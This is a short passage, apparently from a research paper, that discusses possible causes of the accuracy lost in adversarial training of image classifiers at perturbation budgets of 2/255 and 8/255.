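At small budgets, mismatch that people can see is an unlikely cause of lost accuracy, as Lee and colleagues' results at 2/255 suggested. The brittle patterns that Tsipras and colleagues describe are a more likely cause. At 8/255, some of the loss may also come from images that have changed class. The number of invalid test images does not measure this loss, because it reflects errors under attack rather than the effect of such images on training.
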